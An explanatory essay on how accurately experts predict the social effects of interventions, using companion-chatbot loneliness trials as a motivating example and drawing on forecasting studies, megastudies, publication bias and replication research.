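# How well can experts predict the social effects of deploying AI models?

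## What counts as a good prediction of a model's social effects?

An ex ante impact assessment is a prediction of the effects of a policy or product, made before the policy takes effect or the product goes on sale. Many governments require one for major new regulations. In the European Union, the assessment sets out the reasoning behind a proposed measure and the effects its drafters can foresee (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2020). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, advises governments to end each assessment with a plan for measuring how the rule performs. These checks matter because an assessment depends on guesses about what would happen without the rule. In *Retrospective evaluation of chemical regulations*, the OECD calls these analyses "hypotheses of the effects of regulatory actions" and says regulators have little incentive to go back and test them.

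Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now face the task of predicting what a model will do to jobs, schooling, elections and mental health before they release it. California's law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Data can partly show how well anyone can make such predictions, because researchers have collected thousands of forecasts and compared them with what happened. But a forecast can be good in one respect and poor in another.

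Suppose a developer wants to release a companion chatbot, an app for friendship or romance, and a regulator asks whether it will make people more or less lonely. The regulator is asking about a treatment effect, the difference between how lonely people are with the chatbot and how lonely they would have been without it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot over the same period. Comparing users with non-users is a poor substitute, because many people seek out companion chatbots when they are already lonely. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Living with AI Companions* that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being, but that link doesn't show how much of the lower well-being the chatbot causes.

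A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to the chatbot at random, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. Researchers can then attribute a later difference to the chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant effect on loneliness.

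That offers only limited reassurance. Loneliness scales have no natural unit, so researchers usually state effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies across people. A fall of 0.10 SD would take someone from the middle of the loneliness ranking to about the 46th percentile. With some ninety people in each group, a simple comparison has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 SD, so it could easily miss an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 SD in either direction.

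Other studies have found different effects on loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) found that companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with a person did. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 SD in the two-week group relative to the one-day group, which suggests that ordinary use had been making people slightly lonelier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence, calls the findings on AI companions mixed.

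These results don't necessarily contradict one another, because Guingrich and Graziano compared a companion app with word games, while most of Zhao and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The prediction "the chatbot will increase loneliness" is therefore too vague to score. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had AI models turn the published plans of experiments into forecasting questions that specified the intervention, outcome, people, time period and unit, as far as the plans allowed.

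Even a well-specified effect is usually an average, and individual people may be affected in opposite directions. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) recommends thinking about how effects vary between people before estimating the average. If the chatbot makes 10% of users less lonely by 0.5 SD, makes 5% lonelier by 0.4 SD, and doesn't affect the rest, average loneliness falls by 0.03 SD (0.10 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.4). If 15% become lonelier instead of 5%, average loneliness rises by 0.01 SD. A forecaster who understood the users quite well but misjudged this share could get the direction of the average effect wrong.

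### Trials, societies and states of the world

Predicting AI's effects can mean any of three things, and someone who is good at one is not necessarily good at the others.

The narrowest prediction is of a chatbot's effect in a trial, such as how lonely people are after using it for three weeks compared with people who spent those weeks playing word games. Researchers can check this prediction quickly, and random assignment makes it fairly clear whether the chatbot caused the difference.

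Regulators usually care more about the society-wide effect, once use is widespread and people, firms and institutions have adapted. This can even be the opposite of the effect found in a trial. A trial participant who tires of the chatbot can still call a friend. Calling helps less once the friend also spends every evening with a chatbot, and a trial that gives the app to a few hundred scattered strangers will not measure this loss. Adaptation could also reduce a harm, for instance if people learn when to put the app away. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda, makes a similar point about work: AI's eventual impact on wages and employment depends on where workers lose jobs, where employers need more workers, and the indirect effects of those changes. Society-wide effects are also hard to check afterwards, because there is no second society without the chatbot to use as a control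 group.

Other forecasts are about the future state of the world, such as the unemployment rate in 2030 or the share of adults who say they are lonely that year. These are easy to score because a statistical office will publish the number, but that number combines AI's effect with everything else that influences it. If a forecaster predicts 5% unemployment in 2030 because they expect AI to add one percentage point to a rate of 4%, the forecast will be exactly right even if AI adds nothing and a recession adds the point instead. In a boom, the same forecaster could be right about AI's effect and still miss the unemployment rate.

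One could ask a forecaster to predict unemployment with and without a model's release. The difference between the two forecasts isolates the forecaster's view of the model's effect, but nobody can score it directly because only one of the two scenarios will happen.

### Ways to score a forecast

Absolute error is the distance between the forecast and the result, in either direction. If a forecaster expects a chatbot to cut loneliness by 0.25 SD and a trial finds a cut of 0.05 SD, the absolute error is 0.20 SD. Whether that is bad depends on how large effects usually are, so the error needs a benchmark. One simple benchmark, which Vivalt includes when scoring AI forecasts, is predicting zero every time. It is hard to beat where most real effects are small.

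Forecast correlation measures how closely forecasts rise and fall with results, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). It is negative if forecasts tend to rise when results fall. Scale doesn't affect it, so someone who doubles every forecast keeps the same correlation.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. Outcomes that a forecaster gives an 80% chance should happen about 80% of the time. When a forecaster predicts the size of an effect with an 80% range, the range should contain the result in about 80% of cases. In Vivalt's test, the ranges from five of six AI models contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a prediction good, though, because a forecaster who knows almost nothing can achieve it by giving very wide ranges.

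Sign accuracy is the share of forecasts that get the direction of the effect right.

The forecaster in this invented table does very well on some of these measures and badly on another. The figures are reductions in loneliness, in standard deviations (SD).

| Invented intervention | Forecast | True effect | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reminders to call a friend | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
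| Companion chatbot | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Group exercise class | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Weekly call from a volunteer | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shared weekly meal | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The forecaster's ranking of the five effects is perfect, every sign is right, and the correlation with the true effects is above 0.99. But every forecast is at least three times the true effect. The average error is 0.16 SD, whereas forecasting zero for all five effects would have given 0.07 SD. A charity choosing which programme to fund should use these forecasts, but a regulator weighing the chatbot's benefit against a known cost should not, at least until someone corrects their size. The correction is easy if the forecaster is known to overestimate in this way. Dividing every forecast by three, which statisticians call shrinkage, brings the average error below 0.01 SD.

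Real forecasters show a weaker form of the same pattern. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found that forecasters overestimate treatment effects on average, although the average forecast is quite predictive of the result. The choice of accuracy measure can also change whether experts appear to forecast better than non-experts. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts, along with students and other non-experts, to forecast how 15 ways of motivating people would affect their effort at a task. The experts as a group were more accurate than the non-experts, except when accuracy was measured by how well they ranked the treatments.

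### When the direction is open

Help or harm is usually the regulator's first question, and sign accuracy is the measure that fits it. Under one simple set of assumptions it follows directly from the forecast correlation. Suppose that, across many questions, true effects and forecasts both average zero and are jointly normal, so that together they form a two-dimensional bell curve. Call their correlation r. Then:

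sign accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula comes from a classical result that *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) says is usually called Sheppard's theorem. The chance that two such quantities are both positive is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π), where r is their correlation. By symmetry, the chance that both are negative is the same, so the chance that their signs agree is twice this. The forecaster therefore scores 50%, the same as flipping a coin, when r = 0, and 100% when r = 1, because arcsin(1) is π/2.

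The values in between are less flattering than the correlations suggest:

- At r = 0.3, the arcsine is about 0.305. Dividing by π gives 0.097, so sign accuracy is about 60%.
- At r = 0.5, the arcsine is π/6, so sign accuracy is 1/2 + 1/6, or about 67%.
- At r = 0.8, the arcsine is about 0.927, so sign accuracy is about 80%.

A correlation of 0.5 between predicted and actual effects would please most people who forecast human behaviour, but it still means getting the direction wrong one time in three. To be right nine times in ten, a forecaster needs a correlation of about 0.95. Overstating the size of effects doesn't add to these errors, because tripling a forecast does not change its sign. The errors are concentrated among forecasts close to zero. At a correlation of 0.5, a forecast two standard deviations from zero, measured by the spread of the forecasts, has the right sign about 88% of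 the time.

All of this assumes that effects average zero, but in ordinary experiments they mostly don't, because people design interventions to help and funders pay to test the ones that look promising. When Vivalt coded outcomes so that a positive effect was a good one, relatively few results or forecasts were negative. Policymakers also expected positive effects. In the talk *Forecasting Research Results*, Vivalt described earlier work with Aidan Coville of the World Bank in which policymakers did not know how well programmes would work but were sure the effect was above zero.

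When most effects are positive, someone who always predicts a positive effect scores very well. Suppose true effects average 0.10 SD, with a spread of 0.10 SD around that average. About 84% of them are then positive, so this optimist gets 84% of the signs right without knowing anything about any particular intervention. A skilled forecaster whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects, and don't tend to overstate them, gets about 84.5%. Skill adds little to the score here because the forecaster rightly expects most interventions to work, and so predicts harm only about 2% of the time. If effects averaged zero instead, the skilled forecaster would get 67% of the signs right and the optimist 50%.

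The chatbot question looks much more like the second sort. An AI system can free up time for friends, and it can also replace conversations with them. Zhao and colleagues list both possibilities, and both are plausible. So a forecaster with a record of 84% on ordinary experiments has not yet shown much ability to predict the chatbot's effects. An expert or an optimist could have that record, and we would need the correlation to tell which. Neither has had much practice at spotting harm. In the invented setting where most effects are positive, even the skilled forecaster predicts harm for only about one in twelve of the interventions that cause it.

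## How accurately do experts predict the results of experiments?

To tell whether experts are skilled or just optimistic, we need many forecasts recorded before the results are known. Such records were rare until about ten years ago. Economists were already advising governments and firms on which letter or pay scheme would work best, but hardly anyone had checked how often they were right. DellaVigna and Pope's (2018) study of motivation, first released as a working paper in 2016, was an early large-scale attempt to do so.

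### Fifteen ways to motivate a typist

DellaVigna and Pope had nearly 10,000 people do a simple typing task online, with about 550 people in each of 18 versions. The versions differed by roughly one paragraph of instructions. Some changed the pay, while others used psychology, such as comparing people with their peers. Experts forecast the average score in 15 of the versions after seeing the results of the other three, which differed only in the pay per unit of work. Those results gave them a sense of how much effort people make and how much pay affects it. The researchers contacted 314 economists and psychologists, and 208 gave a full set of forecasts.

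The average of these forecasts predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.77 and an error of 5% of the average score. The correlation is imprecise, though, because it comes from only fifteen results. If we treat them as a random sample of possible ways to motivate people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.9.

The 208 experts' individual forecasts missed by 8% on average. The average of their forecasts was much more accurate, and beat 96% of the experts.

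Academic credentials were a poor guide to an expert's accuracy. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and experts with more citations were less accurate. Having written a paper on the motivator in question made no difference, and neither did experience with this kind of online worker. The 147 economics PhD students did at least as well as the academics. When DellaVigna and Pope asked the experts who would forecast best, they favoured highly cited colleagues and expected the PhD students to do worse.

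Absolute errors were somewhat larger for the 158 undergraduates than for the academics, significantly larger for the 160 MBA students, and much larger for the 762 online workers. But all three groups ranked the treatments just as well as the academics did. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results, which is 1 when the two orderings are identical, averaged about 0.4 for individuals in all four groups. It was about 0.8 for each group's average forecast, and the online workers' average reached 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the academics.

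If forecasts and results together form a two-dimensional bell curve, a forecaster with a rank correlation of 0.4 picks the better of two treatments about 64% of the time. This rises to about 82% at a correlation of 0.83 and about 90% at 0.95.

The online workers ranked the treatments well but missed the actual scores by a lot, because they misjudged how much effort people make in general. Someone who predicts scores of 1,400, 1,500 and 1,600 when the true scores are 1,900, 2,000 and 2,100 has the order exactly right but is 500 points too low each time. That error doesn't matter to a manager choosing among pay schemes, but it can matter when the question is whether something helps or harms. Adding the same amount to every forecast effect can turn a predicted harm into a predicted benefit, which tripling every effect cannot do. So the academics' advantage, though modest, may matter more to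 a regulator asking whether one effect is positive or negative than to someone choosing the best of fifteen treatments.

Past accuracy was a better guide to who would forecast well than credentials were. DellaVigna and Pope compared people's accuracy on one pay treatment with their accuracy on the rest. Non-experts who were 100 points closer on that treatment tended to be about 30 points closer on the others. Academics who were 100 points closer tended to be 9 points closer on the others. DellaVigna and Pope then used accuracy, effort and confidence to pick the fifth of undergraduates and PhD students most likely to forecast well. On forecasts not used in the selection, these students beat the academics by 15%.

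### A hundred projects on one platform

The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post studies and invite forecasts of the results, provides a much broader test than a typing task. DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024. These drew 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. According to the platform's newsletter, more than 4,700 people took part. In 2024, researchers asked for predictions about non-compete agreements, a financial education campaign on Italian television, ways to save water in Andalusia and the effect of women's action committees on political participation.

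The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Top Forecasters* (2025), a public leaderboard, measures absolute error in units of the outcome's baseline standard deviation, so that accuracy can be compared across such different questions. If test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a forecast that misses by 3 points is off by 0.2 standard deviations. A second score compares people with the average prediction on the same question, which makes it harder to score well by answering only easy questions.

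The forecasts were informative but, on average, considerably too large. In a summary of the paper posted on the social network Bluesky, Vivalt advised people who collect forecasts to cut the predicted effect sizes by about half. A good correction also allows for noise, so this advice doesn't quite mean that the forecasts were twice too large. A forecast that is partly guesswork should be adjusted towards a typical effect even if the forecaster isn't optimistic.

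DellaVigna and Vivalt released the paper in November 2025 and revised it in April 2026. In the first version, they described academics as slightly more accurate than non-academics. In the revision, they dropped "slightly" and added a method for improving forecasts by shrinking them and giving more weight to the accurate ones. I wouldn't read much into the dropped word, since Vivalt had already called the gap clear when the first version appeared.

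Both versions report that expertise in a study's field does not increase accuracy, as DellaVigna and Pope had found with typists. Academics therefore seem to have a general advantage, perhaps a sense of how large effects usually are, to which specialist knowledge adds little. This may be partly because a good survey describes the intervention and the outcome in detail, which gives every respondent much of what a specialist knows. If so, a regulator would still want loneliness researchers to help write the questions about a companion chatbot, even if other academics can answer them equally well.

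People also choose which surveys to answer, so the specialists and non-specialists who respond may differ in more than their knowledge. A randomised comparison would deal with this problem. *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (Franzoni and Stanaj, 2026) describes such a trial, planned to run until mid-March 2026.

Forecasters who said they were more confident were less accurate, which Vivalt (2025) attributes to overconfident individuals. Within each forecaster's own predictions, however, higher confidence was weakly associated with greater accuracy. For example, a cautious forecaster might rate her confidence at 4 and 6 out of 10 on two questions and miss by 0.12 and 0.10 SD, while a brash one might rate his at 8 and 9 and miss by 0.25 and 0.22 SD. Each is more accurate on the question they feel surer about, but the more confident forecaster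 is less accurate on both.

In the typing study, by contrast, more confident PhD students, MBA students and online workers tended to be more accurate. Participants in that study expressed their confidence differently, by estimating how many of their 15 forecasts would be within 100 points of the actual result. Perhaps that concrete question made people less likely to overstate their confidence, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

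DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that some people were consistently more accurate than others across studies. A panel of motivated repeat forecasters did well, but repeat forecasters in general did not have the same advantage, so answering more surveys is probably not enough to gain it. The panel members were paid, and the platform recruited them, so we can't tell how much of their accuracy came from selection and how much from effort.

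### Choosing policies and predicting replications

The widest survey of such forecasts is *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025), a meta-analysis, which pools results from many studies. It covers 104 papers from 2015 onwards that collected human predictions of a study's results, with more than 3,000 outcomes and 41,000 forecasters in total. The evidence overlaps with DellaVigna and Vivalt's because 24 of the studies recruited forecasters through the same platform, according to an earlier presentation by Evans and colleagues.

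In one test, which is close to what a policymaker needs, they compared pairs of policies that researchers had tested on the same outcome, and checked whether the policy with the better forecast also had the better result. They tried six ways of combining the forecasts, including the mean, the median, the most pessimistic forecast and the share of forecasters who preferred each policy. Some of the six beat random guessing, which would be right half the time.

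That is well below the 82% implied by the academics' ranking in the typing study. Noise in the experiments may explain part of the gap. Suppose one policy is better by 0.05 SD, and the trial measures the difference with a standard error of 0.10 SD. The trial will then rank the two policies correctly only about 69% of the time, so even a forecaster who knew which was better would score about 69%. But forecasters also make real mistakes. In a trial of incentives for health workers in Sierra Leone, which a World Bank blog describes, the most successful scheme was not the one most people had expected to work best.

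Evans and colleagues also tested whether the measured results differed from zero and from the average forecast. The results differed significantly from the forecast more often than from zero, so a fair number of them must have been closer to zero than to the forecast. Bowen (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, which reports five studies with 640 professional behavioural scientists. Their predictions were no more accurate than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and were often less accurate.

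Informative forecasts can still be less accurate than predicting no effect if nobody corrects their size, as in the invented loneliness table, so this result conflicts less with DellaVigna and Vivalt than it seems to.

Some forecasts are instead about replications, which repeat an earlier experiment to see whether its finding holds up. According to Evans and colleagues, a replication usually counts as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Researchers often collect these forecasts through prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if the study replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents means roughly a 70% chance of replication.

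*Predicting replicability* (2021) pooled 103 findings from four such projects. The markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly. The correlation with outcomes was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for average survey answers. Evans and colleagues report slightly lower correlations, 0.54 for markets and 0.47 for surveys.

Whether 73% accuracy is impressive depends on how many findings replicated. If 60% had failed, someone who always predicted failure would have been right 60% of the time. The forecasters also knew the original result and only had to judge whether to believe it, a large advantage that experts lack when a regulator asks them about a new model.

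### Why averages beat individuals

Averaging forecasts improves accuracy because people's errors partly cancel. If one expert's forecast is 0.2 SD too high and another's is 0.2 SD too low, their average is right. An error that all the experts share stays in the average, however many of them there are.

Suppose that all experts share an error of 0.10 SD, and that each also has an independent error of their own with a typical size of 0.20 SD. With n experts, the typical error of the average (the square root of its mean squared error) is:

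typical error = √(0.10² + 0.20²/n)

| Experts averaged | Typical error (SD) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 |

Averaging the forecasts of five experts brings almost three-quarters of the possible gain in accuracy, and adding more experts after 25 helps little. In the typing study, DellaVigna and Pope likewise found that averaging just five forecasts greatly improved accuracy. The error was 8% for individuals and 5% for the average of all 208 experts, so by the same formula an average of five should miss by about 5.7%.

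In some of the typing treatments, most experts were more accurate than the average forecast. This can happen when a few extreme forecasts pull the average away from the true effect. For example, if the true effect is 0.10 SD and five people forecast 0.08, 0.10, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.60, the average is 0.20 and four of the five are closer to the truth. But nobody knows in advance whose forecast will be far off, and it may be a different person next time.

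Shared errors are more worrying when it is unclear whether an effect is helpful or harmful, because a larger panel can look more authoritative while being more likely to get the direction wrong. Suppose a chatbot reduces wellbeing by 0.05 SD, but every expert overlooks the same way it causes harm, which raises all their forecasts by 0.10 SD. Their forecasts then center on a benefit of 0.05 SD. If each expert also makes an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.20, a single expert has a 40% chance of correctly predicting harm. That chance falls to 29% for the average of five experts, 11% for 25, and less than 1% for 100.

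Experts may make the same errors because they read the same papers, in which successful interventions may be over-represented, or because they talk to one another before they answer. Asking the same AI model is a newer cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI assistance as a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult one authoritative source. To limit shared errors, a regulator can collect forecasts separately, before any discussion, and recruit people from different disciplines, though neither step removes errors common to all the disciplines.

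### How hard were the questions?

These questions are not a random sample of what a government might want to know. In the platform's first year, its economics projects came mostly from development and behavioural economics, according to BITSS's *Emerging benefits and insights from a year of forecasting*. Economics and field experiments also dominate the 104 papers in the meta-analysis, which included only forecasts that a study's own researchers had collected or helped to collect.

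This selection could bias the record either way. Researchers who expect a surprising result have a reason to collect forecasts, because wrong forecasts show that the result was surprising. That would make experts look less accurate than they are. But studies with a clear intervention and a ready-made outcome measure are easier to turn into a survey and probably easier to predict, which would make experts look more accurate. Vivalt notes that, among the trials used to test AI forecasters, the best-documented ones may also be the easiest to forecast. The 34 platform projects without results may add to the bias if slow studies of long-run effects are over-represented among them.

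Some newer questions are closer to the ones AI developers face. In 2025 the Social Science Prediction Platform hosted surveys on the uptake and effects of an AI-driven mental health app in Mexico, and on a curriculum in India that teaches students to control their use of social media and smartphones. Both surveys concern particular programmes rather than the effects of an app used across a whole country.

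Even a fair sample of past experiments could overstate forecasters' accuracy, because a correlation depends on how much the effects vary across questions. Forecasters can fairly easily guess that a large cash grant will do more than a text message, and a set of questions with many such contrasts will produce a high correlation. For example, if a forecaster's errors are typically 0.10 SD and true effects average zero with a spread of 0.20 SD, the correlation between forecasts and effects is about 0.89, and about 85% of forecasts have the right sign. If the effects have a spread of only 0.05 SD, as they might when benefits and harms nearly cancel, the same errors give a correlation of about 0.45, and sign accuracy falls to about 65%.

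## Where do forecasts of experiments go wrong?

The most consistent error is overestimating effects. Forecasters on the Social Science Prediction Platform did so on average, and forecasts for some large field experiments have been far too high.

*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) reported a megastudy, one large experiment that tests many interventions at once on the same outcome, with 61,293 members of an American gym chain. It compared 53 four-week digital programmes of messages and small rewards, designed by scientists from 15 universities, with a control group that went to the gym about 1.5 times a week. Twenty-four programmes produced a statistically significant increase of 0.14 to 0.40 visits a week.

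Ninety practitioners from behavioural science companies forecast how much the programmes would increase gym visits. According to Bowen, they expected the average programme to add 2.5 visits a week, roughly fifteen times the actual increase of about one visit every six weeks. Their forecast implied that a few text messages and small payments would take the typical member from 1.5 visits a week to four.

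### How predicting nothing beats the experts

Bowen compared these forecasts with a null model, which predicts that every programme has no effect. Bowen scored them by squared error, averaging the squared gaps between the forecasts and the true effects, and adjusted for the fact that a trial only estimates the true effect. A forecast beats the null model on this score only if it lies between zero and twice the true effect. If a programme adds 0.17 visits a week, anyone who forecasts more than 0.34 does worse than someone who forecasts no effect.

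Bowen did the same for forecasts of the effects of 22 text messages encouraging Walmart customers to get a flu vaccine, and of trials by two American "nudge units", government teams that test small changes to things like letters and emails. The last column of this table is the square of the experts' average overestimate.

| Forecasts of | Experts' squared error | Null model's squared error | Average overestimate, squared |
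|---|---|---|---|
| Gym programmes (visits a week) | 6.0 | 0.03 | 5.4 |
| Flu vaccine texts (people per 100) | 64 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Nudge-unit trials (percentage points) | 55 | 7.5 | 11.4 |

The last column gives the lowest squared error that the group's average forecast could have, because averaging doesn't remove an overestimate that the experts share. In all three cases this figure is higher than the null model's error. The estimates for the flu and nudge-unit trials are too uncertain to show whether averaging could have made the experts more accurate than the null model. For the gym programmes, averaging the forecasts of even an unlimited number of such practitioners would have left a much larger error than the null model's.

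Experts also overestimated results other than the effects of interventions. In the typing study, economists expected a two-week delay in payment to reduce people's scores by 71 points, but it reduced them by about 25. Psychologists gave the average published study a 54% chance of replicating when the true figure was about 32%, and they would have scored better by giving every study a 50% chance.

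The comparison doesn't test whether a forecaster can rank options or predict the direction of their effects, both of which matter a great deal to a decision-maker. A null model can do neither, because it predicts the same effect, zero, for every option. The scientists correctly expected the flu messages to help. All 22 raised vaccination rates, by an average of about two people per hundred. A health service that followed the null model because it scored as more accurate would have sent no messages.

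Sources also disagree about how wrong the flu forecasts were. Bowen puts the scientists' average forecast at 4.5 extra vaccinations per hundred people, about double the true effect. Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, reports that the scientists underestimated the effect by around 25%. They may differ because a few very high guesses pulled the average above the true effect while the typical guess was below it. The uncertainty range for the scientists' squared error, 15 to 185, would fit that explanation.

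### Could the trials be to blame?

Milkman and colleagues also concluded that forecasters could not tell which gym programmes would work best. Collins thinks this is premature. Each forecaster saw only three programmes, and each programme got about five forecasts from practitioners. The trial was also noisy. With around 1,000 members per programme, it could reliably distinguish two programmes only if their effects differed by at least about 0.32 visits a week, and the largest effect was 0.40.

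Some forecasters may also have misunderstood what they were judging. The programmes used points of different values, and they expected more from a reward of 725 Amazon points per planned visit, worth $0.52, than from a reward of 300 points, worth $1.08.

The gym study is weak evidence that experts can't rank interventions, but much stronger evidence that they overestimate the interventions' effects. Noise pushes some estimates up and others down, whereas Bowen found that the practitioners significantly overestimated the effects of all 53.

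A later megastudy was large enough to remove most of this doubt. In *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024) tested ways to encourage COVID-19 boosters among 3.66 million customers of CVS, an American pharmacy chain. Seven interventions were text reminders, and an eighth added a free round trip to the pharmacy with Lyft, a ride-hailing company. About 5.1% of people who received no messages got a booster at CVS within 30 days. The basic reminder and the reminder with a free ride each raised this by 1.0 percentage points.

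The researchers asked 163 behavioural scientists with PhDs to forecast the results. The scientists expected free rides to work best, with an increase of 6.6 points, compared with about 3.4 for the reminders. They overestimated the effect of every intervention, by a factor of between two and seven. The 199 laypeople surveyed made the same mistake about rides, and overestimated the effects by a factor of between six and 21. The White House had run a similar free-ride scheme with Uber and Lyft in 2021, but nobody evaluated it.

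The experts' forecasts had a correlation of only 0.24 with the results, but I think this is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because the best and worst interventions differed by just 0.26 points. The mistake about rides is stronger evidence, because the trial could easily have detected a three-point advantage and there wasn't one. Everyone in the study had already had their first COVID-19 vaccinations, though, so rides might do more for people who have never managed to reach a clinic.

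Milkman and colleagues offer a good explanation for the size of the errors. The experts' forecasts for reminders resembled published results from places where many more people were getting vaccinated anyway. A message that raises uptake by a fifth adds six percentage points if 30% of people would have been vaccinated without it, but only one point if 5% would have. The experts seem to have remembered the published effects without adjusting them for the low baseline vaccination rate.

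### Learning from the trials that reach print

Published effects can mislead experts even when the starting point is similar, because journals publish an unrepresentative set of trials. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared 126 trials by two large American nudge units, covering 23 million people, with similar trials in academic journals. The nudges in journals increased the targeted behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for those from the nudge units.

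The main reason is that small trials produce erratic estimates and journals favour the striking ones. The typical nudge in the journals was tested on 484 people, compared with about 10,000 in the nudge units. A trial of 484 people could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, which implies a standard error of about 2.25 points, so an estimate has to exceed about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points, every trial of this size that finds a significant benefit will overstate it at least threefold. Trials with lower estimates are much less likely to be published. In the 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant result had about a 10% chance of publication.

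Nudges had larger effects in academic journal studies than in trials run by nudge units. "RCTs to Scale" attributes about 70% of this gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. For instance, academics more often dealt with people in person, while the nudge units relied on letters and emails. An earlier working paper version suggested that selective publication could account for the whole gap, so the share depends on the statistical model.

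DellaVigna and Linos also asked 237 people to forecast the average effects in the published trials and in the nudge units' trials. The median forecast for the published trials was 6 points, a little low. For the nudge units it was 4 points, nearly three times the true average. Researchers who had never run a field experiment expected 5 points for the nudge units, and those who had run at least five expected 3.5. The 28 forecasters who worked in nudge units came close, at 1.95. But they expected only 3.3 points for the published trials, far below the true average of 8.7. Each group seems to have assumed that other trials were like the ones it knew.

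This qualifies the earlier finding that specialist knowledge doesn't help. It may help when specialists have seen all the results, including the dull ones. AI developers could have a similar advantage over outside researchers if they keep and consult records of every internal trial. But specialists who know the average effect may still not know which intervention will do best. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to forecast the effects of 14 individual nudges, the relationship between forecasts and results was positive but statistically insignificant, and about as strong for experienced forecasters as for inexperienced ones.

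The problem extends well beyond nudges. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* repeated tests of 274 published claims and found that the median effect size, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. A forecaster who took the original results at face value would expect effects two and a half times too large.

Studies get the direction of an effect right much more reliably than its size. *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism* (van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek, 2026) analysed about 180,000 studies from 16 collections. After adjusting for selective publication, it estimated that statistically significant results have the right sign at least 96% of the time, but that an exact repeat would reach significance in the same direction only 58% to 78% of the time. A failed replication is therefore weak evidence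 that the original study got the direction wrong. These estimates don't apply to studies with serious flaws or dishonest analysis. They also don't help much with effects close to zero, because a trial of ordinary size will rarely find a significant result.

### When the setting changes

Even a large and honest trial measures an effect in one place, on one group of people. Vivalt (2020) examined how well such results carry over to other settings, using 635 papers on 20 types of development programme, including microfinance, school meals and deworming, and found that effects varied a lot between studies of the same type. Summarising the research, Robert Wiblin (2018), of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote that the typical result differs from the average of similar earlier studies by almost 100%.

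If earlier programmes improved test scores by 0.10 SD on average, a miss of 100% means that the next one improves them by 0.20 SD or not at all. If it falls slightly further short, it lowers scores. Some of this variation is sampling error, since two trials of the same programme will give different estimates. But some is systematic, since programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after Vivalt adjusted for sample size.

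One would expect that pattern if a programme's effect depends on who runs it and who receives it. Bryan, Tipton and Yeager (2021), in *Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution*, argue that most effects vary in this way, so studies of the same intervention should often disagree. Forecasters can therefore do better than the simple average. Vivalt found that accounting for each study's characteristics appreciably reduced the unexplained variation. For example, a trial run by ordinary teachers is probably a better guide to how a tutoring chatbot will affect pupils in ordinary state schools than a larger trial with the developer's own staff in the classroom.

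Even the nudge-unit trials, which covered millions of people, did not measure the society-wide effect, because they only compared people who got a letter with people who didn't.

### Ignoring the pilot

A small trial in the right setting should help correct an inflated forecast if forecasters take notice of it. In the Pakistani province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, politicians recorded phone messages for their constituents, some of which included a question that people could answer by pressing a key. Researchers tested whether this improved people's opinions of their politicians and government. It had no significant effect in either a pilot with 1,200 households or the full trial.

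The researchers asked 280 academics, students and policy staff to forecast the full trial. Their average forecasts were often more than five times the measured effect. The researchers also randomly varied what people knew for each forecast. Before predicting how many people would answer the politician's question, some learned that the pilot had found no effect. This news lowered the prediction by 16 percentage points among forecasters who said they were unfamiliar with this area of research, but made almost no difference among those who said they knew it. Lowering the prediction was the right response, because forecasters generally overestimated how many people would answer.

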